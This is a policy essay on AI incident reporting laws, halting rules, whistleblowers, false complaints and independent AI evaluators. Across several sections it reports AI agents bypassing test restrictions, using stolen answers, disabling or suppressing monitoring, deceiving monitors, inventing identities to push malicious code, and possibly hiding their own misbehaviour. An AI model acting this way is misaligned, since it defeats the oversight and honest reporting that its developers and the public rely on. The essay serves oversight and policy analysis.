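| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
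| White House statement, October 2026 | Immediately | None specified |

The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. If a halt costs $100 million, that fine makes hiding harm signals unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds about 14%, compared with 99% for California's $1 million fine. The actual European fine could be lower, though, and Roche's experience suggests that companies may doubt they will ever have to pay it.

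These deadlines typically start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't penalize slow detection. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but a 15-day deadline starting in late September would have made little difference.

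If a company detects harm late, it may also have deleted the evidence by then. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that some attacks on AI agents may take longer to discover.

Federal law adds little. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But CNA reported in September that no broad federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the four-day rule may soon apply to it, but that rule would not cover an injury to a chatbot user, which is not a cybersecurity incident.

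### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

The attack on Hugging Face was one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, yet OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the facts known in July with the definition of a reportable incident that the three states share. The attack did not fit any of the three categories, out of four, that require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

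The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The attack would have to meet three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this.
- The developer was not running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This was probably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills inside a closed environment, not inviting an attack on a real company.
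- The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no physical injuries.

Arnold and Llerena wrote within days of OpenAI's announcement, and later evidence may have strengthened the case for deception. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. But a company has to decide whether the law requires a report before an investigation has settled whether its models were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it first.

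OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, well within California's 15-day deadline. The law matters more when a company would prefer to stay silent, as OpenAI initially did about the German wiki. The wiki case also caused no known injuries, so whether the law required a report would again have depended on the disputed fourth category.

According to Hoefer, three US agencies published a broader definition in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, and the agencies also want reports of near misses. The attack on Hugging Face easily meets this definition,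 but compliance is voluntary.

The invented chatbot's 40 serious harms a week would probably fall outside both American definitions, as they would fall outside OpenAI's own reporting procedure. The European code covers deaths and serious harm to health, so a provider of one of the most capable models would have to report such cases if it linked them to its model. The European rules are therefore the most likely of these to produce the signals that a halting rule depends on.

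Even a complete report may not reach anyone who can halt a model. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what agencies can share about models companies use internally, because the federal government usually handles threats to national security. They also object that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, which would rarely be enough to decide on a halt.

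### From threats to relief in Washington

The White House responded sternly after Anthropic volunteered that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. Stan quotes its leaders as warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A developer deciding whether to disclose a similar incident would have noticed that this warning followed a voluntary report.

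According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, said on 12 October that existing product-liability law could help hold developers accountable. He also said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves.

A month later the force was discussing protection instead. On 12 November its officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed official, said existing standards might discourage companies from sharing important information.

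Other accounts describe a narrower plan. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites a government spokesperson who said the task force had discussed encouraging operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. If these accounts are right, the plan would protect the victims of an attack but not necessarily the developer whose model carried it out.

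A bank that suffers an attack doesn't lose anything if the model responsible goes offline. Every report from a victim makes it harder for the developer to hide the incident, which would make developers more likely to report. Hugging Face and RubyGems both announced attacks before anyone had connected those attacks with OpenAI.

Congress may return to requiring companies to report. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting and a government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Laseter would presumably want to know how closely reporting and halts are linked. A company has less to fear from reporting if officials investigate before deciding on a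 halt than if its report triggers one automatically.

### When a report becomes evidence

Bonta's lawsuit shows why developers might fear disclosing problems. It cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report the company published a month later about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Arnold and Llerena similarly say that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

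But a company can be sued over what it fails to disclose as well as over what it discloses. California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and says its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. In a separate case, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

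The size of the penalty is hard to predict. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta says there are 80 known incidents, and if each counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and there were a million, the total would be $2.5 billion. Kaplow and Shavell's result depends on a calculation that a company cannot do if it cannot tell which figure to expect.

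One solution is a safe harbour, a legal promise of reduced or no punishment for those who report promptly and in good faith. Without one, the developer that faced a $100 million halt and $200 million in damages would report only if the fine for hiding exceeded $2.7 billion. If a safe harbour removed the damages but not the halt, an honest report would cost $100 million. Hiding would still carry a 10% chance of losing $300 million plus the fine, so a fine above $700 million would make reporting the cheaper choice.

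However, that safe harbour would save the company $200 million by denying compensation to the people it injured. A fairer version would stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them sue using medical records, chat logs and other material that predates it. This would protect the company less, because a lawyer who knows that an incident happened can ask for the logs, but the company would still be freer to write frankly about what went wrong.

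Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers anonymize reports and combine several into one. Such reports would help a government learn about common failures, but they would be much less useful for a halting rule, because an official can't stop a dangerous model without knowing which one it is. Developers could submit combined reports for minor near misses and name any model that has injured someone.

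### Employees who speak up

Penalties work better when employees can expose what their company hides. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 now gives it to certain employees of AI developers. In the earlier example, 50 people each had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, and only a penalty of about $57 million or more would deter hiding. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 4%, the chance of discovery would rise from 64% to 87%, and about $15 million would be enough.

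That is still far more than California's maximum fine. If only five people know, and each has a 4% chance of telling, the chance of discovery is about 18% and the penalty has to exceed roughly $440 million.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and mainly concern catastrophic dangers. They apply to disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. Someone on a complaints desk who saw colleagues discarding reports of injuries would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations. But if no law required the company to report those injuries, discarding the complaints might not be a violation.

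A reward could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which may not make up for losing a well-paid job and valuable stock. Rewards may also encourage weak accusations, so someone would have to check each claim before halting a model.

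### Punishing false complaints

If developers face penalties for hiding harm, it seems fair to punish people who make false reports of it. US federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency materially false information. SB 53 forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks from their models, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A halting rule would also have to deal with lies from people who want a model stopped.

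A large fine can deter honest victims more than dishonest rivals. Suppose a rival would gain $10 million from a halt. If a $1,000 batch of false complaints raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point, it is worth $100,000 to the rival. A 5% chance of a $1 million fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost, so the rival goes ahead. Now suppose an injured user thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the authorities will wrongly call the complaint a lie. The same fine gives that user an expected cost of $1,000, and someone who expects no money from complaining may well keep quiet.

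Better detection would distinguish the rival from the injured user more effectively than a larger fine. If investigators traced half of all false batches, a fine of just under $200,000 would be enough to deter the rival, and the injured user's expected cost would fall to about $200. A regulator would need to know who the senders are to trace them, but it could keep their names from the developer.

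The law should also treat a knowingly false complaint differently from a mistaken one. Patients in New Zealand who blamed their symptoms on the new Eltroxin tablets were sincere, even if many of them were wrong. Punishing them would have discouraged others from reporting a real defect. The law could penalize only people who knew their report was untrue, and take away any profit they made from it. Losing that profit would matter far more to a short seller than to a patient.

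A law that punishes only deliberate lies can still favour one side. California once made it a crime to file a knowingly false complaint against a police officer, and required complainants to sign a warning that they could be prosecuted. In *Chaker v. Crogan* (2005), a federal appeals court struck down the criminal provision, partly because a witness who lied in the officer's favour during the same investigation did not face the same penalty. A law that punished users for inventing injuries, but did not punish developers for knowingly denying real ones, would have the same fault.

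## Whether independent monitors report more truthfully

A law against false statements about harm works only if someone can find out who made them. Governments often leave that job to private auditors, but the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't choose or pay their auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

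Since 1996 Gujarat has required some factories to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Auditors had good reason to be lenient, because a factory that disliked its report could hire someone else. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors therefore probably reported measurements they had not taken.

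The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

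Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups. These are the approximate shares of readings that fell within the legal limits:

| System | According to the repeat checks | According to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Changed | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The changes reduced false reports of compliance by 81%. Under the old system, auditors tended to choose figures that would not attract attention. They reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while repeat checks found levels in that range at only 19%.

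About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the changed system, mostly because water pollution fell. Part of that difference comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

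### Which change made the auditors more honest

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Some firms audited plants in both groups, however, so they can rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not chosen or paid it.

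There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the other group. But every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Those auditors had already reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before the bonus, so the other changes must have had some effect.

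The changes probably depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency still attracts business even when someone repeats a fifth of the readings. A plant can also bribe an auditor whom the regulator assigned at random if nobody repeats the readings.

More frequent inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the experiment's funders, describes a second test in which retired regulators roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. An AI evaluator whose findings have no consequences could have the same problem.

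Gujarat's system would be hard to copy exactly for AI. An engineer can take another reading from the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can repeat a test of an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides the model. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations have experience of investigating advanced AI.

### How a drug trial guards against both errors

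The sponsor of a drug trial might play down deaths, but it might also abandon a good drug after a run of bad luck. To guard against both, trials normally let only the data and safety monitoring board see interim results for each treatment. This prevents the sponsor from adjusting its counting rules to suit the results and investors from trading on them. Board members are supposed to have no financial stake in the outcome, which is why the contract between Merck and the chair of the VIGOR trial's board caused a dispute.

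Many trials, like VIGOR, also have a separate panel that judges each reported event without knowing which drug the patient took, so a member who wants to help or harm the drug doesn't know how to rule in a doubtful case. The developer of the hypothetical chatbot could similarly hide from its reviewers whether an injured user had the old version or the new one.

Written stopping rules limit the risk of stopping a trial because of a chance result. At the usual 5% threshold, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one if the board tests once, and about a 14% chance if it tests five times during the trial. One common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. At the second of five tests, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it in only about one in 800 trials, while at the last test one in 24 is enough. Boards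 often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and they treat stopping rules as guidance because no formula can anticipate every kind of injury.

The invented chatbot's halting rule has no such protection in its first week, when three verified harms in a million sessions stop the release. If the true rate is one per million, half the limit, there is an 8% chance of three or more harms that week. If the developer kept the chatbot at the 1% stage for four weeks and applied the rule each week, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 28%. If the true rate is four per million, there is a 24% chance that two or fewer harms would occur and the release would continue, even if every victim reported. Three cases are a good reason to slow the release and investigate further, but weak grounds for withdrawing a product permanently.

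### Evaluators who work from outside

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the most independent monitors of AI because the government pays for it. It published the results of its 122 test runs on 4 August 2026, a week after they ended. The findings were awkward for the institute too. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that during its tests, agents invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the attempt failed only because the maintainer refused. Also on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. But the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and it cannot halt a release.

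Researchers can avoid this dependence by using only public traces, such as the posts on the German wiki, so that no company can edit what they publish. But these traces may not show whose agents were responsible, as with the attempts on a Canadian government website that Transluce described.

METR and Redwood Research had more evidence when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers at first had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If the researchers had split the messages between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than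 human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the AI agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

METR and Redwood accepted tighter limits on publication for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. The evaluators could not independently disclose what the company removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

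### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's programme had begun by 15 October. Six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

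UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. But METR is there by invitation, unlike bank inspectors, whom a bank can't remove.

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research and said it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator five months later.

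In November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. Anthropic removed some of the evidence that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the full document as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this warning.

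OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they interview |
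| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

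This falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the German wiki case, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Geek's Russian-language article *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that Apollo's starting date was still unknown when OpenAI announced the agreements.

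Apollo's terms limit how it can use what staff tell it, which is particularly important for harm signals. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that colleagues have been discarding reports of injuries. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not know what it was.

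Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni is not a neutral source, but employees who even suspect he is right have a reason to stay quiet.

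### Evaluators who rely on the developer

Even an evaluator with good access mostly sees records the developer created. Those records may be incomplete even if nobody at the company has tampered with them. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and it wanted companies to protect monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

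The ban on customer data is a bigger obstacle to verifying injuries to users. METR can examine how Anthropic trains and tests its models, but it cannot read a customer's conversation to check whether Claude gave dangerous medical advice. The embedded programmes are therefore better suited to finding agents that escape from tests than to verifying the complaints that the invented chatbot's halting rule depends on.

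Independent evaluators are also limited by what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An honest evaluator can accurately report that a model behaved well in 1,000 simulations and still be wrong about how it will treat the public.

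Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which creates the same financial conflict as in Gujarat. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding evaluators who have significant other business with the company they evaluate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could put Accenture's income from the partnership at risk, though Faculty may still do excellent work.

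METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore hurt METR less than most other evaluators, but it would still lose the access that makes its work valuable.

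Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty stops a developer from cancelling audits when they become inconvenient. But if the developer can still choose and pay the auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. The state could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

### Evaluators who exaggerate or give in to pressure

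Evaluators might recommend too many halts, since they don't bear the losses from a halt. Suppose missing a real harm would damage an evaluator's reputation 20 times as much as stopping a harmless model. The evaluator would best protect its reputation by recommending a halt whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, where campaigns were common, a surge of complaints meant a 17% chance of harm. This evaluator would recommend halting every model with such a surge, and about five in six of those models would be harmless.

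People who work on AI safety may also expect to find danger, and so may their donors. The November findings are mild evidence against this in METR's case, because its staff had not expected AI to be speeding up research so much, according to the same blog post. A better safeguard is to reward accuracy. A second team could recheck 20% of an evaluator's decisions, and the evaluator could earn less for wrongly accepting complaints as well as for wrongly rejecting them.

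Developers, rivals and campaigners could all lobby an evaluator. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but such control would also let a company hide an embarrassing finding.

Random selection makes lobbying less effective. Suppose a five-person panel judges complaints about the invented chatbot, and a lobbyist has won over ten of the 50 qualified people. If a regulator draws the panel by lot, those ten have only about a 5% chance of forming a majority. If the developer or a campaign group picks the panel, it can choose all five members from those ten. The draw helps only if there are enough qualified people, which is another reason to train more of them.

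### Slowing down first, then verifying

The invented chatbot's developer needs to respond quickly to complaints without letting unverified complaints withdraw the product. One possible procedure is:

1. A surge of complaints moves the chatbot back to 1% of users for a week, and everyone else returns to the old version.
2. An outside panel draws a random sample of the complaints and checks them against the developer's logs and the complainants' medical or financial records.
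3. If at least three complaints in a sample of 100 are genuine, the chatbot stays at 1% while the panel checks the rest.
4. Only verified cases count towards a full halt.

Suppose the chatbot has reached 10% of users when 500 complaints of serious harm arrive in one week. Thirty are genuine, and the developer's supporters have sent the other 470 to keep reviewers from finding them. When the developer's reviewers could read only 50 reports a week, this tactic kept the release going. Under the new procedure, the surge in complaints slows the release instead.

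Now suppose that a rival sent most of the 500 complaints and only five are genuine. The panel doesn't know which of these situations it faces, but a sample of 100 usually distinguishes them:

| Who sent the false complaints | Genuine complaints | Average number in the sample | Chance that the chatbot stays at 1% | Can these complaints cause a full halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's supporters | 30 of 500 | 6 | 96% | Yes, at the 21st verified case |
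| A rival | 5 of 500 | 1 | 6% | No |

If the panel makes a mistake in the rival's case, the developer loses some time, but the mistake cannot turn five genuine cases into 21. In the supporters' case, the panel would have to check about 340 complaints on average to find the 21st genuine one. At 100 a week, that would take three to four weeks. During that time the chatbot would cause about three reported harms a week instead of 30, because only a tenth as many people would be using it. Extra reviewers would shorten the wait, and the developer would have good reason to want them.

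The panel has to choose the sample itself, and the developer has to produce the logs within a few days. Complainants can consent to the release of their own conversations, which avoids opening other customers' data. If a log is missing, the panel should record the complaint as unresolved rather than false and look for other evidence. If many logs are missing, the chatbot should stay at 1%, because otherwise the developer could end the slowdown by deleting logs. The panel should also publish how many complaints it rejected and why, so that others can check whether it is dismissing reports of real harm.

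None of this helps if the victims never complain. Serious harm is too rare for the panel to find reliably by reading random conversations. At four harms per million sessions, a panel that read 10,000 of them would have a 4% chance of finding one or more. Automated screening can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 5,000 of the week's 10 million sessions, and these include 20 of the 40 harmful ones. If the panel reads 500 of the flagged sessions at random, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one harmful session. That finding could trigger the same slowdown as a surge of complaints. The panel would also have to test the screening software, since a developer could tune it to overlook the harms that matter most. It would also need a privacy rule for reading conversations without each user's consent.

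A rival could still send false complaints every week to keep the chatbot at 1%. Suppose each week's slowdown is worth $200,000 to the rival, a batch of complaints costs $1,000, and the rival has a 5% chance of being traced and fined $1 million. The expected cost is $51,000 a week, so the campaign is profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of being traced reaches about 20%, which is more realistic if a panel is already contacting complainants and checking their records. After one false surge, the panel could also check the next batch before slowing the release. But if those complaints were genuine, ten times as many people would have used a dangerous chatbot while the panel was checking.
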